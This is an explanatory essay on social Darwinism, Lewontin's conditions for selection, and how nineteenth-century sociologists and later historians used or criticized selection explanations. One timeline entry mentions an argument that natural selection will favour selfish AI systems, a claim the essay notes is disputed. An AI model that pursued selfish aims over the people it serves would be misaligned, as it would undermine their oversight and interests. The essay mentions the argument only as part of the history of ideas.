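# Social Darwinism and the discrediting of selection explanations in social science

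## What a selection explanation is and what "social Darwinism" has meant

In a selection explanation, a custom, an institution or a kind of firm is common because people copied its rivals less or because the rivals died out. Biologists routinely explain the traits of plants and animals this way. For much of the twentieth century, many social scientists distrusted the method. They associated it with nineteenth-century evolutionary sociology, which treated society as developing by natural laws, and with the causes this sociology had supposedly served: unregulated markets, eugenics, imperialism and war. The usual name for the sociology and these causes together is "social Darwinism".

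"Social Darwinism" is a critics' label for applying ideas of struggle and selection to human society. Hardly anyone has ever used it for their own views, and its meaning has shifted several times. Hodgson (2024) suggests in *Social Darwinism Revisited* that worry about the label still keeps social scientists away from Darwinian ideas, though he concedes that it is hard to measure how common or strong this worry is. Judging whether the distrust is fair requires a politically neutral definition of selection.

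### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) gave the definition that most later writers use. It reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, where "fitness" means success in leaving descendants, not strength or merit). Descendants tend to resemble their ancestors (inheritance). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

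Suppose a town has 100 workshops, 50 using method A and 50 using method B. Over a generation, new workshops replace all the old ones. Each new founder trained in one of the old workshops and keeps its method. Every ten A workshops leave twelve successors, and every ten B workshops leave eight. The new generation therefore has 60 A workshops and 40 B workshops, so A's share has risen from 50% to 60%. At the same rates, the next generation has 72 A workshops and 32 B workshops, which brings A's share to about 69%.

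In general, if p is A's present share, and a and b are the average numbers of successors that an A and a B workshop leave, then A's next share is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by a/b, which is 1.5 here. After five rounds A has about 88% of the town, although no owner has changed method and nobody needs to have understood why A did better.

The change depends on every one of these conditions. If all 100 workshops had used A from the start, there would have been no other method for A to replace. If every ten workshops of either kind had left ten successors, A's share would have stayed at 50%. If the new founders had forgotten their training and picked a method by coin toss, the next generation would have split about evenly, however many more successors the A workshops had left.

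Inheritance can also be partial. If one founder in ten switches to the other method, A's share after the first round is 58% instead of 60%. Boudry and Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that real populations meet them to varying degrees. They cite companies that borrow ideas from competitors as an example of inheritance across lines of descent, and argue that selection matters less as those lines become tangled. So selection may explain rather little about a population that meets Lewontin's conditions.

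Lewontin worded the inheritance condition a little too strongly by requiring fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the trait, rather than fitness, has to be passed on. In the town, A's share would still have risen to 60% even if its advantage had vanished after one generation. Godfrey-Smith also shows that if both types leave two offspring each, the type that reproduces sooner spreads.

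Godfrey-Smith's hardest case here is a die-off without reproduction. Suppose ten B workshops go bankrupt and nobody founds new ones. A's share rises to 50 out of 90, or about 56%, yet no successor has inherited anything. He is inclined to treat such culling as part of natural selection but not the whole of it. Economists who explain firms' behaviour by bankruptcy often have little more than culling in mind. It is sensible to count their accounts as selection explanations, as long as one remembers that a die-off can only thin out methods already in use.

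The three conditions do not require genes, scarcity or fighting, though people associate all of these with Darwin. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve in the same way if the resemblance between parents and offspring were cultural. He also gave the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster increases its share without taking anything from the other. The same would happen in a growing town if every ten A workshops left fifteen successors and every ten B workshops left ten. A would grow from 50 workshops to 75 while B stayed at 50, so A's share would again be 60%.

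Hodgson and Knudsen emphasize in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that selection is also compatible with deliberate choice. Workshops using method B may leave fewer successors because customers compare the goods and prefer those made by method A.

### The same result without selection

Suppose the town again starts with 50 workshops of each kind, but this time the owners of ten B workshops learn method A. The town now has 60 A workshops and 40 B workshops. A's share has risen from 50% to 60%, as before, but no workshop has closed and none has left more successors than another. Someone who saw only the two percentages could not tell which process had produced them. They would need to follow individual workshops, and for most customs and institutions of the past nobody kept that kind of record.

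Levins and Lewontin (1983) named this contrast in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*. In a "variational" process, the proportions of different types change while the members stay the same, whereas in a "transformational" process the members themselves change. Their example of a transformational process is the cosmos, where the population of stars evolves because every star goes through the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. They classed all theories of human history as transformational and knew of no variational process outside the living world. This is compatible with Lewontin's earlier remark about cultural inheritance, despite the apparent tension, because the conditions for selection may be general enough to cover culture even if history has not in fact worked that way.

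The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Philosophy of Biology*, draws the same distinction in economics, between two explanations of why businesses behave as if they were maximizing profit. One is that managers are rational and well informed, and adjust to the market. The other, which is a selection explanation, is that managers are nothing special, but inefficient firms go bankrupt and disappear.

Sober also allows for selection among ideas, in which an idea's fitness is the number of people who adopt it (its "students", as opposed to babies). In the case of the ten converts, method A was fitter than method B by this measure, because the owners found it more attractive. There may therefore have been selection among methods, even though there was none among workshops. A selection explanation is incomplete unless it specifies what the population consists of, and much of the argument about whether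 culture "really" evolves by selection comes from leaving this out.

### Three claims under one label

With the example in hand it is possible to separate three claims that critics, and some of the people they criticized, have run together.

The biological claim is that people differ in what they inherit, and that society took its present form because some kinds of people left more descendants than others. In the town, this would mean that A's owners were born with an aptitude for the method, had larger families, and passed the aptitude on. The institutional claim is that customs or organizations survive or spread at different rates. The workshop story as first told is an example, and it would hold even if no owner had children. The moral claim is that whatever wins deserves to win. In the town, this would mean that method A ought to have prevailed and that helping the B workshops would have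 been wrong.

The biological and institutional claims can imply opposite outcomes for the same trait. Sober describes a model by the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman of the fall in Italian birth rates from about five children per woman to about two. Having a small family was biologically much less fit, since women who did so left fewer descendants. The trait could not have spread if daughters had copied only their mothers. It spread because women also copied their peers and their mothers' contemporaries, and found small families attractive even when few people around them had one. Sober notes a large gap in the model, which works out the consequences of small families being attractive but does not explain why educated women came to prefer them. Still, the model shows that a custom can spread by cultural selection even when biological selection works against it.

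The moral claim follows from neither of the others. Method A might be cheaper because it is ingenious or because A workshops tip their waste into the river, and the percentages would be the same in either case. A method can therefore spread through a town while harming it, so a selection explanation also differs from a functional explanation, which accounts for an institution by its benefits to society. Hodgson makes the general point that the occurrence of selection is no reason to think its results morally acceptable or superior. It is a separate, psychological question whether people who hear such explanations come to approve of the outcome anyway.

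People have applied the label to different combinations of these claims. Émile Gautier, a French anarchist, published a tract called *Le darwinisme social* in 1880 against people who used Darwin to defend capitalist competition, which is mainly the moral claim. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons defined social Darwinism in 1932 as "the application of Darwinian concepts of variation and selection to social evolution". By that definition, the institutional claim alone counts as social Darwinism, and so does the workshop example. Bernhard Stern, a Marxist social scientist, complained in 1941 of writers who saw only biological factors at work and thought that capitalism usefully selected superior stocks, which combines the biological and moral claims.

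The historian Mike Hawkins gave the most careful definition, in 1997. As Hodgson reports it, the social Darwinist holds five beliefs: that biological laws govern all organic nature, including humans; that population growth presses on resources and creates a struggle for existence; that advantageous physical and mental traits spread through inheritance; that selection and inheritance over time produce new species and eliminate others; and that all this extends to many, if not all, aspects of culture. None of these is a moral claim, so someone could hold all five and still deplore the results of selection.

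Whether someone counts as a social Darwinist depends on the definition. In 1950 Gloria McConnaughey asked whether Darwin himself was one. She answered that he plainly was if the term means applying natural selection to ethical and social problems, but plainly was not if it means using selection to support imperialism and racism and to oppose social reform.

### Four neighbouring terms

Use-inheritance is the belief that habits and abilities acquired in life pass to offspring. Its best-known advocate was the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The usual example, which Levins and Lewontin repeat, is a giraffe that stretches for the treetops and passes a longer neck to its offspring. This process doesn't require selection, because every giraffe changes and none has to die without offspring.

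Group selection is selection in which whole groups, such as tribes or nations, survive or spread at different rates. Lewontin derived it by replacing "individual" with "population" in his conditions, though he said that in 1970 there was almost no direct evidence for selection at levels other than the individual. Its political implications are mixed because it can favour cooperation within a group, but does so through the success of some groups over others.

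Eugenics is a programme to improve a human population by controlling who has children. It is a policy, not an explanation, and it makes sense only to someone who accepts some version of the biological claim.

Laissez-faire is the policy of leaving markets and individuals free of state intervention. It conflicts with eugenics, at least when the state controls reproduction, but critics have called both social Darwinism. In 1907 Colin Wells, the only author Hodgson found openly recommending "social Darwinism" in the early journals, favoured both eugenics and a form of individualism.

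### From 1859 to today

- 1859: Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species*.
- 1863: The novelist Samuel Butler predicts, in "Darwin Among the Machines", that machines will one day hold supremacy over the world.
- 1864: The English philosopher Herbert Spencer publishes *Principles of Biology*, with the phrase "survival of the fittest".
- 1871: Darwin discusses human cooperation and group selection in *The Descent of Man*.
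- 1877: The term "social Darwinism" makes its earliest known appearance in an academic journal.
- 1899: The American economist Thorstein Veblen writes of the natural selection of institutions.
- 1932: Parsons widens the label to cover any use of variation and selection in social science.
- 1944: The historian Richard Hofstadter publishes *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, and use of the label soars.
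- 1950: The economist Armen Alchian brings selection back into the theory of the firm.
- 1965: The psychologist Donald Campbell sets out a general account of variation and selection in culture.
- 1975: The biologist Edward O. Wilson publishes *Sociobiology*, and critics accuse him of using science to justify the status quo.
- 1979: The historian Robert Bannister disputes that a school of social Darwinists ever existed.
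- 1997: Hawkins replies that social Darwinism was a coherent world view.
- 2023: The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems, a conclusion that Boudry and Friederich dispute.
- 2024: Hodgson finds that many social scientists still resist Darwinian ideas.

Scholars have read this record in four ways. Some historians hold that social Darwinism was a real doctrine with followers and victims. Bannister, Hodgson and other revisionists argue that it was largely a label that critics applied to people who agreed about very little. Others object on nonpolitical grounds that selection cannot explain society, because people learn, plan and remake their institutions in ways that other organisms do not. A fourth group defends generalized Darwinism, the thesis that variation, inheritance and selection describe change in any suitable population, including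 institutions. They maintain that social science can use selection explanations without adopting the old politics.

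## What nineteenth-century evolutionary sociologists argued

All four groups of scholars appeal to much the same books, published between the 1850s and the First World War. As in the workshop example, we can ask what varies in each author's theory, how it passes from one generation to the next, and whether some variants outlast or outbreed others. Each author's politics also matter, because much of the distrust of selection rests on the assumption that selection theories went with one kind of politics.

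### Spencer: mostly effort, with some selection

Herbert Spencer worked as a railway engineer and a journalist before he became the best-known philosopher of evolution in the English-speaking world. His main work, the nine-volume *A System of Synthetic Philosophy* (1862–93), gave a systematic account of biology, sociology, ethics and politics based on his evolutionary theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* explains. He had already sketched much of his view of society in *A New Theory of Population*, an essay that the *Westminster Review* published in 1852, seven years before Darwin's *Origin*.

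The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to outrun the supply of food. Spencer agreed, but thought that this pressure would eventually bring itself to an end. He defined life as "the co-ordination of actions". A cell co-ordinates two actions, taking in matter and oxidizing it, while a farmer co-ordinates draining, ploughing, sowing, harvesting and selling over several years. Spencer argued that the more an organism develops its powers of co-ordination, chiefly through its nervous system, the less it can reproduce. In his account, crowding makes people think harder, so the farmer studies chemistry, the manufacturer improves his machines, and the shipowner looks for abler captains. Over generations this mental exercise enlarges the brain and so lowers fertility. The process stops when each couple brings only two children to maturity, and by then earning a living takes no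 more effort than people enjoy.

As evidence that brains were growing, Spencer cited average skull capacities of 76 cubic inches for Australians, 82 for Africans, 86 for Malayans and 96 for the English. These figures compare peoples living at the same time, so they cannot show growth in any of them. Spencer had to assume that Aboriginal Australians represented an earlier stage of the English. Many evolutionary sociologists likewise assumed that all peoples pass through the same stages of development and that some have stopped at earlier ones.

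Spencer introduced selection near the end of the 1852 essay. He wrote that families and races whom hardship does not stimulate to greater mental activity are "on the high road to extinction", and gave Ireland as a recent example. He added that those who die early are on average the least able to preserve themselves, so the survivors who continue the race are "the select of their generation". The passage includes variation, differential survival and inheritance, and in it Spencer makes the biological claim about people, not the institutional claim about customs. Ireland is a poor example even on his own terms. The famine of the 1840s killed about a million people who depended on a blighted crop, and nothing suggests that they had been less capable of mental effort than the survivors.

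In Spencer's 1852 argument, selection only reinforces what effort has begun. He gave it a larger role in *The Principles of Biology* (1864), which he wrote after reading the *Origin* and in which he coined "survival of the fittest". There he credited Darwin with discovering that selection can produce new adaptations as well as weed out the sick. He called selection "indirect equilibration" and contrasted it with "direct equilibration", in which individuals adjust to their conditions and pass the changes on through use-inheritance.

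Spencer thought that some traits could only have come from selection. A tortoise's shell meets no more pressure or friction than the skin of other animals, so use cannot have thickened it. He thought the extinct Irish elk showed the limits of selection. Its antlers weighed more than a hundredweight, and heavier antlers are useless, or worse, unless the skull, neck, shoulders and forelegs all grow stronger too. He found it incredible that chance variations in so many parts should occur together. The parts would grow in step if a stag's exertions strengthened them all and its offspring inherited the result. A present-day biologist would answer that the parts can improve by turns, in small steps, and that each stag's bones and muscles adjust to their load during its lifetime, an adjustment that need not be heritable.

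The elk mattered to Spencer's sociology because he thought the same difficulty grew with the complexity of life. If one individual survives by speed, another by eyesight and a third by caution, selection has little power to increase any one trait. He concluded that adaptation among civilized people was mainly direct, and that selection did little more than destroy those too feeble to live "even with external aid". He argued that society kept most of the weak alive and that few people except criminals had fewer children than average because of their inferiority, so selection could hardly produce any special quality of body or mind. He allowed that it acted freely in struggles between societies.

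Spencer did not change his mind. In a later passage, reprinted in New Learning Online's *Herbert Spencer on the Survival of the Fittest*, he called natural selection "a chief cause (though not, I believe, the sole cause)" of evolution. When he reissued a defence of use-inheritance in 1887, he explained that a chief reason for writing it had been the dóctrine's bearing on psychology, ethics and sociology. By his own account, selection explains most of what plants and simple animals are like but rather little about modern Englishmen. Although he coined "survival of the fittest", he attributed social progress to people exerting themselves and passing on the benefit.

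Spencer's best-known general law has even less to do with selection. In his essay *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), he argued that everything develops from the uniform to the varied. An embryo begins as similar cells and develops distinct organs. Similarly, a society begins with men who each hunt, fight and make their own tools, and ends with rulers, priests, merchants and hundreds of trades. He thought this happened because every cause tends to have more than one effect. The process doesn't require rivals to fail, and Spencer applied the law to the solar system as well as to society. It is a transformational theory in Levins and Lewontin's sense, like their example of the ageing of stars.

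Albert Keller (1915), a sociologist at Yale, complained in *Societal Evolution* that Spencer's general law of evolution was philosophy and not science. He quoted Spencer's final version of the law, about matter passing from "incoherent homogeneity" to "coherent heterogeneity", and asked, "Who can refute this? Yet who can use it?" He also blamed Spencer's influence for social scientists' habit of equating evolution with progress, whereas Darwin's theory concerned adaptation, which may include decline. Keller's charge that the general law was not science is fair, but it applies less to Spencer's account of war and trade, which makes more definite claims.

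Spencer set out that account in *The Principles of Sociology* (1876–96). A "militant" society is organized for war and resembles an army, with a central command, fixed ranks and compulsory co-operation. In an "industrial" society people co-operate by voluntary contract, and the state does little beyond protecting them from force and fraud. Few real societies are purely one or the other. Spencer explained the militant type largely by group selection. When neighbours fight, the better-organized society conquers or absorbs the rest, and small tribes become large states. Once war declines, the habits of peaceful exchange gradually change people's characters, and government loosens its control. He expected societies to keep competing in peacetime, and those that produced the most people fitted for industrial life to succeed.

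Herbert Spencer opposed state poor relief because he thought it removed the discipline that made people improve, and he opposed colonial conquest because he thought it would revive militant habits. Both arguments depend more on how hardship or war changes the character of the people who live through it than on who dies.

### Competing tribes and nations

Several other writers gave a central role to selection between groups, which Spencer confined mostly to war. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin used it to explain how morality could have evolved. He argued that when two tribes competed, the one with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would win, other things being equal. In time, a tribe with these qualities in still greater measure would defeat it, and so moral qualities would slowly spread through the world.

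Darwin saw a serious objection, that selection among individuals should make brave and self-sacrificing people rarer within a tribe. The brave die in battle more often than the rest, and a man who sacrifices himself for his comrades may leave no children. Darwin thought that an advantage to the tribe could outweigh the disadvantage to the individual, but he gave no numbers.

Suppose there are two tribes of 100. The first has 80 loyal and 20 selfish members, and the second has 20 loyal and 80 selfish. In the first tribe, every ten loyal members leave 12 children and every ten selfish members leave 14. In the second, which fares badly in war, the figures are six and eight. The next generation has 96 loyal and 28 selfish people in the first tribe, and 12 loyal and 64 selfish in the second. The loyal share has fallen inside both tribes, from 80% to 77% and from 20% to 16%. Yet it has risen from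 50% to 54% across the two tribes combined, because the mostly loyal tribe has grown and the other has shrunk.

The gain is temporary unless something renews the differences between tribes, since selfish members keep becoming more common within both tribes. Group selection also needs a mostly loyal tribe to begin with, which Darwin explained by other causes. People who can reason learn that those who give help usually receive it. Helping becomes a habit, and he thought that habits kept up over many generations were probably inherited. He gave most weight to praise and blame. A man who risks his life for glory inspires others to do the same, and may benefit his tribe more by this example than by leaving children who inherit his high character. Darwin treated inventions similarly. The members of a tribe copy a clever man's new snare or weapon, and the tribe then supplants its neighbours. His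 theory of society therefore combines group selection with use-inheritance and imitation.

Darwin was more pessimistic than Spencer about selection in modern nations, but milder about policy. He wrote that asylums, poor laws and vaccination let weak people survive and have children, and that this "must be highly injurious to the race of man". But he held that people could not suppress their sympathy for the helpless without damaging "the noblest part of our nature", so they had to bear the bad effects. He suggested only that the weak might refrain from marrying, which he thought "more to be hoped for than expected". He also wrote that civilized nations were supplanting "barbarous" ones wherever climate allowed, mainly through their superior arts, and treated this as another case of tribes replacing tribes. Keller, who revered Darwin, wished he had never attempted this part of the book, because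 he lacked his usual wealth of data.

Darwin took the idea that obedience wins wars from Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, whose essays on the subject began to appear in 1867. In *Physics and Politics* (1872), Bagehot argued that early people needed law of some kind far more than they needed good law, because any group that obeyed a single head would defeat families who obeyed nobody. The groups that lasted, he wrote, had formed a "cake of custom", a body of rules that covered the whole of life and did not separate church from state. In his account, Rome and Sparta succeeded because they drilled their citizens, and Athens, which he admired more, lost.

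Bagehot offered two accounts of how customs are passed on. The first was use-inheritance. He believed that training leaves traces in the nerves and that children inherit some of the resulting aptitude. To illustrate the effect of training, he retold a story of a practical joker who shouted "Attention!" at an old soldier carrying his dinner home; the man's hands snapped to his sides and his mutton fell in the gutter. The second account, which has lasted better, was imitation. Writers unconsciously pick up the style of the newspaper they write for, and the editor turns away those who cannot. A nation likewise copies some locally successful type of person, so that a national character is "but the successful parish character". The newspaper example meets all three of Lewontin's conditions without biological inheritance.

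Bagehot's main evidence for selection between nations was the steady growth of military power. Napoleon, he observed, could certainly have beaten Alexander. Selection would explain this growth if weak nations had disappeared and strong ones had multiplied. However, Bagehot also wrote that nations copied the best weapons, and copying alone could have produced the same trend. His more original argument was that the rigid custom that enables a nation to win then prevents it from changing, which he believed was why most nations had stopped progressing. He thought nations could escape this through government by discussion. Though a liberal, he held that freedom suited only peoples with a long history of discipline.

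Ludwig Gumplowicz, a Polish-born professor of law at Graz in Austria, explained all of history as conflict between groups. His *Der Rassenkampf* ("The Struggle of Races", 1883) is less biological than the title suggests, because he used "race" mainly for groups held together by language, religion and common interests. He argued that states begin when one group conquers another and lives off its labour. Law then fixes the inequality between them, and the struggle continues between classes. Keller recommended him as an eloquent guide to group conflict. The theory involves little selection, though, because the conquerors usually keep the conquered alive to work for them, so the same groups persist in a new arrangement. Gumplowicz expected no lasting progress and thought that reformers could do little to change this.

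Benjamin Kidd, a British civil servant, argued in his best-selling *Social Evolution* (1894) that religion helps societies compete. He accepted the German biologist August Weismann's view that acquired habits are not inherited, and concluded that a population degenerates if selection stops, so progress requires constant rivalry. But rivalry makes many people miserable for the sake of generations they will never meet, so they have a rational interest in ending it. Kidd thought that only religion could persuade people to put future generations first, because self-interest gives them no reason to make this sacrifice. He argued that societies with such a religion outlast those without one.

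Kidd's account is an institutional selection explanation with a definite mechanism, and it does not require the religion to be true. Its evidence is weak because Kidd argued from the success of Western Christian nations, which differed from their rivals in much besides religion. He opposed socialism because it would suspend competition, but he favoured reforms that gave the poor a fair chance to compete. In *The Control of the Tropics* (1898) he argued that Western nations should govern tropical countries as a trust for civilization.

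### Competition, planning and mutual aid

The American debate was about what a government should do for its own citizens. William Graham Sumner, Keller's teacher and predecessor at Yale, distinguished two ideas that others treated as one. He used "struggle for existence" for people's effort to win a living from nature, and "competition of life" for the rivalry among people making that effort. Where land is plentiful, as on the American frontier, one farmer's success takes nothing from another's, so competition is mild. It intensifies as land fills up. Sumner stated this as a law of population, which Keller adapted. Under this law, population tends to rise to the limit that the environment can support, given the state of technology and the standard of living.

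In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883) and other writings of the period, Sumner argued that liberty rewards industry and thrift, and that a state which relieves idleness must take the money from somebody who works. He sometimes described this as a choice between the survival of the fittest and the survival of the unfittest. He hardly discussed whether the thrifty had more children, or how they passed thrift on to them. His argument is about incentives and justice, and it would lose little without the Darwinian phrase. Sumner also did not favour big business in every respect. He fought protective tariffs for most of his career, and in 1899 he attacked the American annexation of Spanish colonies.

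Lester Ward, a US government palaeobotanist, used biology against this position. In *Dynamic Sociology* (1883) he stressed how wasteful nature is. A plant or fish may produce thousands of seeds or eggs for every one that reaches maturity. Farmers, by contrast, protect their crops from competition, and protected plants grow larger and better than wild ones. Ward concluded that human intelligence allows a society to replace blind competition with planning. He wanted governments to begin with education for everyone, because he thought ability was far more widespread than opportunity. He also believed in use-inheritance, so he expected education to benefit later generations too.

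Ward's farm example proves less than he wanted, since selection still happens on a farm, with farmers rather than nature choosing which plants reproduce. But the example does show that the winners of an unregulated competition need not be what people want, which is enough to answer anyone who infers laissez-faire from natural selection.

In 1888 the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin disputed this in a series of articles that became *Mutual Aid* (1902). While exploring Siberia and northern Manchuria in the 1860s, he had looked for bitter struggle between members of the same species, but had mostly found animals struggling together against snow, frost and flood. He argued that sociable species rear more young and survive hardship better, so the fittest are usually those that help one another.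 He traced the same tendency through village communities, medieval guilds and free cities, and concluded that people could manage without a state.

Kropotkin's account of mutual aid among animals is a selection explanation, close to Darwin's argument about loyal tribes, but the explanation is weaker for humans. Kropotkin showed that people repeatedly form associations for mutual support, but he also recounted how centralized states crushed the free cities from the sixteenth century on. So in his own history, the form of society he thought best lost to one he thought worse. Selection could explain that outcome, but it would not support his anarchism.

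### From peoples to customs

In most of these theories, selection preserves or removes individuals or whole peoples. But the American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), proposed "a natural selection of institutions". He used "institutions" to mean widespread habits of thought about particular relations and activities, such as private property or the monogamous family. He argued that these habits are handed down from the past and suit the conditions of that time. Because conditions keep changing, and each new institution changes them further, a society's habits are always somewhat out of date.

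Veblen argued that social change comes mainly through economic pressure. When population, skill or technology changes, some people can no longer earn a living as they used to. They have to take up new work that conflicts with old ideas of what is right and respectable, and they are the most ready to revise those ideas. The wealthy feel this pressure least. Veblen attributed their conservatism to a dislike of changing habits that everyone shares but the rich have less need to overcome, not to calculated selfishness. He thought that because other classes copy the rich, innovation comes to seem vulgar, and the caution of a small class slows the whole society.

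Veblen declined to settle whether institutions change through selection. They might change because some ethnic types, with their characteristic temperaments, survive better than others, or because individuals adapt and later generations inherit what they acquired. He wrote that for his immediate purpose, which it was "need not be a question of serious importance", but it matters a great deal for a selection explanation. The ethnic account is a biological claim about people. The adaptation account resembles the example of the ten workshop owners who learned method A, and by itself involves no selection among people or firms. He also mentioned selection between particular habitual views, which comes closest to his own phrase, but he did not examine which competing habits gained adherents and why. His account of the leisure class does not depend on the answer, because it needs only unequal exposure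 to economic pressure.

Sumner also wrote about customs, in *Folkways* (1906). As Keller summarizes the theory, people "begin with acts, not with thoughts". They try to meet a need by clumsy trial and failure, and learn from pleasure and pain what works. When many people settle on the same way of acting, it becomes a folkway. Once the group believes that its welfare depends on a folkway, that folkway becomes part of the "mores", and breaking it seems dangerous as well as odd. Nobody designs the system, and members of each group tend to regard their own ways as the only right ones, which Sumner called ethnocentrism.

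Sumner gave no special attention to the link between folkways and Darwin's theory, but Keller made it the subject of his book. Keller thought earlier attempts at a "Social Darwinism" had been of far less practical benefit to social science than Darwin's work had been to biology, because social scientists used words such as variation and selection as loose analogies. He claimed that customs literally undergo variation and selection. He argued that evolution can occur without biological heredity if something else serves the same function, just as a projectile follows a parabola whether gas or muscle propels it.

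In Keller's theory, people pass on customs through learning. A child is born without manners and acquires them "line upon line". The elders teach the code, and after their death the fear of their ghosts helps to preserve it. Variation comes from individuals who try new ways of meeting a need, and from contact between groups. Selection comes mainly from conflict between people who hold different customs, and a code declines when its followers die or submit to others. Keller considered war the original agent of this selection and probably the most efficient one. Within a society, persecution has also destroyed religious customs by destroying the sects that held them. He gave separate chapters to "rational selection", in which people choose customs deliberately.

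Keller recognized that some customs persist without being useful. Among his examples of harmful customs is a report that in some declining Shingu tribes of Brazil, the old men were supposed to have the young wives and the young men the old ones. He argued that such customs can last as long as a group avoids serious competition, and that others last because too much depends on them. One of his examples of the second kind, from a newspaper, is the size of English bricks. Builders once made bricks larger to evade a tax, so Parliament fixed the legal size. The standard size outlasted the tax because builders based all their calculations on it. *Between Sumner and Galton* (2024), a study of Keller's sociology, summarizes him as holding that only the folkways that promote social welfare persist, but these cases show that he heavily qualified that claim.

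Keller's account has all the parts of a selection explanation, applied to customs instead of inborn qualities. Reviewers welcomed the book, according to *Between Sumner and Galton*. Its weakness is that Keller deliberately kept illustrations to a minimum and left readers to supply their own. He offered a framework and many suggestive cases, but no detailed history of one custom displacing another in which the evidence rules out persuasion or coincidence. He also kept the interest in heredity and eugenics common among American reformers of his day, so his theory of cultural selection did not by itself lead him away from biological ideas about human quality.

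### The authors compared

| Author | What varies | How it passes on | What selection does | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | Abilities and habits; whole societies | Mainly use-inheritance | Little among civilized people; more between warring societies | Laissez-faire; against conquest |
| Darwin | Intellect and moral feeling; tribes | Heredity, inherited habit, imitation | Spreads morality between tribes, probably not within them | No programme; help for the weak despite its cost |
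| Bagehot | Customs and national characters | Imitation and "inherited drill" | Favours disciplined nations in war | Liberal |
| Gumplowicz | Groups with different interests | Group life and law | Little, since the conquered usually survive | Sceptical of all reform |
| Kidd | Religions and the societies that hold them | Belief and heredity | Favours societies whose religion sustains rivalry | Equal opportunity at home; empire in the tropics |
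| Sumner | Industry and thrift; later, folkways | Hardly discussed; later, custom | More a phrase than a mechanism in the early work | Laissez-faire; against empire |
| Ward | Abilities and knowledge | Education and use-inheritance | Wasteful, and replaceable by planning | State planning and universal education |
| Kropotkin | Degrees of co-operation | Instinct and custom | Favours sociable species | Anarchism |
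| Veblen | Habits of thought; ethnic types | Custom and heredity | Named, but without a settled mechanism | Critical of the wealthy |
| Keller | Customs | Teaching and imitation | Removes customs, chiefly through group conflict | Sympathetic to eugenic concerns |

Few of these writers offered a full selection explanation of society. The closest were Keller, on customs in general, and Darwin, Bagehot and Kidd, on competing groups. Spencer and Sumner, whom later critics most often called social Darwinists, relied mainly on effort and incentives in their explanations.

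Their politics ranged from Kropotkin's anarchism to Kidd's imperialism, and how much an author's theory relied on selection did not predict the author's politics. Kidd's theory required constant selection, and he wanted to widen opportunity for the poor, while Spencer thought that selection did little in civilized societies and opposed state help for the poor. Kropotkin and Spencer both wanted less government, Kropotkin because he thought co-operation was natural and Spencer because he thought people learned from hardship.

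## The view that social Darwinism was a real doctrine that did harm

Historians who hold this view argue that from the 1860s to 1945 many people in Europe and America shared certain beliefs about heredity, struggle and selection, and that these beliefs helped to cause or excuse great cruelty. They can accept that Kropotkin, Kidd and Spencer wanted very different societies. Their strongest evidence comes from eugenics. American states sterilized at least 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany about 400,000.

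The view requires that people reasoned from selection to a policy, and that the policy was harsher or easier to defend as a result. It does not require Darwin's theory to imply the policy. Selection reasoning might have driven a policy, justified one that people wanted for other reasons, or merely supplied fashionable words for it. We can blame the doctrine for the harm only in the first two cases.

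### Hofstadter's two phases

The best-known statement of the view is Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which divides the doctrine's history in the United States into an individualist phase and an imperialist and racial phase. Paul (2003) explains in *Darwin, social Darwinism and eugenics* that Hofstadter was a New Deal liberal whose target was laissez-faire conservatism.

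The individualist phase lasted until the 1890s. Americans saw their own society in the "tooth-and-claw" picture of nature, and the dominant groups used it to present competition as good in itself. The argument suited a middle class that hoped to rise by its own efforts, but that class turned against it as competition ruined more people and successful entrepreneurs became monopolists.

Critics of individualism had argued that in nature the cohesion of the group matters more for survival than the self-assertion of its members. Hofstadter observed that advocates of expansion could apply this argument to nations and races. Americans had used "survival of the fittest" chiefly to defend business competition at home, and now they used it to defend conquest abroad. This imperialist and racial phase ended with the First World War, when Americans began to associate Darwinian militarism with Germany.

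Hofstadter did not blame Darwin. He called Darwinism "a neutral instrument" and thought Kropotkin's reading of it was as logical as Sumner's. He held that people accept social ideas less because they are true than because they suit existing interests. This makes the harm harder to prove, because a middle class that already admired competition might have opposed regulation without a biological argument. Hofstadter added that ideas have effects as well as causes, but this does not show how much the Darwinian argument contributed.

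He also concluded from this history that biological ideas such as the survival of the fittest are "utterly useless in attempting to understand society". The history does not establish this. Sterilization and racial conquest rested on biological claims about people, so they are poor evidence against the claim that firms or customs spread by selection.

### One structure, opposed politics

In *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, Hodgson (2004) says that Hofstadter identified social Darwinists by their use of phrases such as "natural selection" and "struggle for existence". This test is weak because a writer can use a phrase without adopting the reasoning behind it. Mike Hawkins proposed a stricter test in a 1997 book on European and American thought.

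In the chapter *Defining Social Darwinism* (1997), Hawkins divided every social theory into a "world view" and an "ideology". The world view is a set of assumptions about nature, humanity's place in it, and change over time. The ideology explains how people interact, criticizes existing arrangements and prescribes better ones. Hawkins classed social Darwinism as a world view made up of the five beliefs listed earlier, which run from biological law and population pressure to the evolution of culture.

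The five beliefs leave open whether the struggle is between individuals, classes or nations, whether a person's own efforts can change what their children inherit, and whether selection still operates in modern society. People who answer these questions differently will favour different policies.

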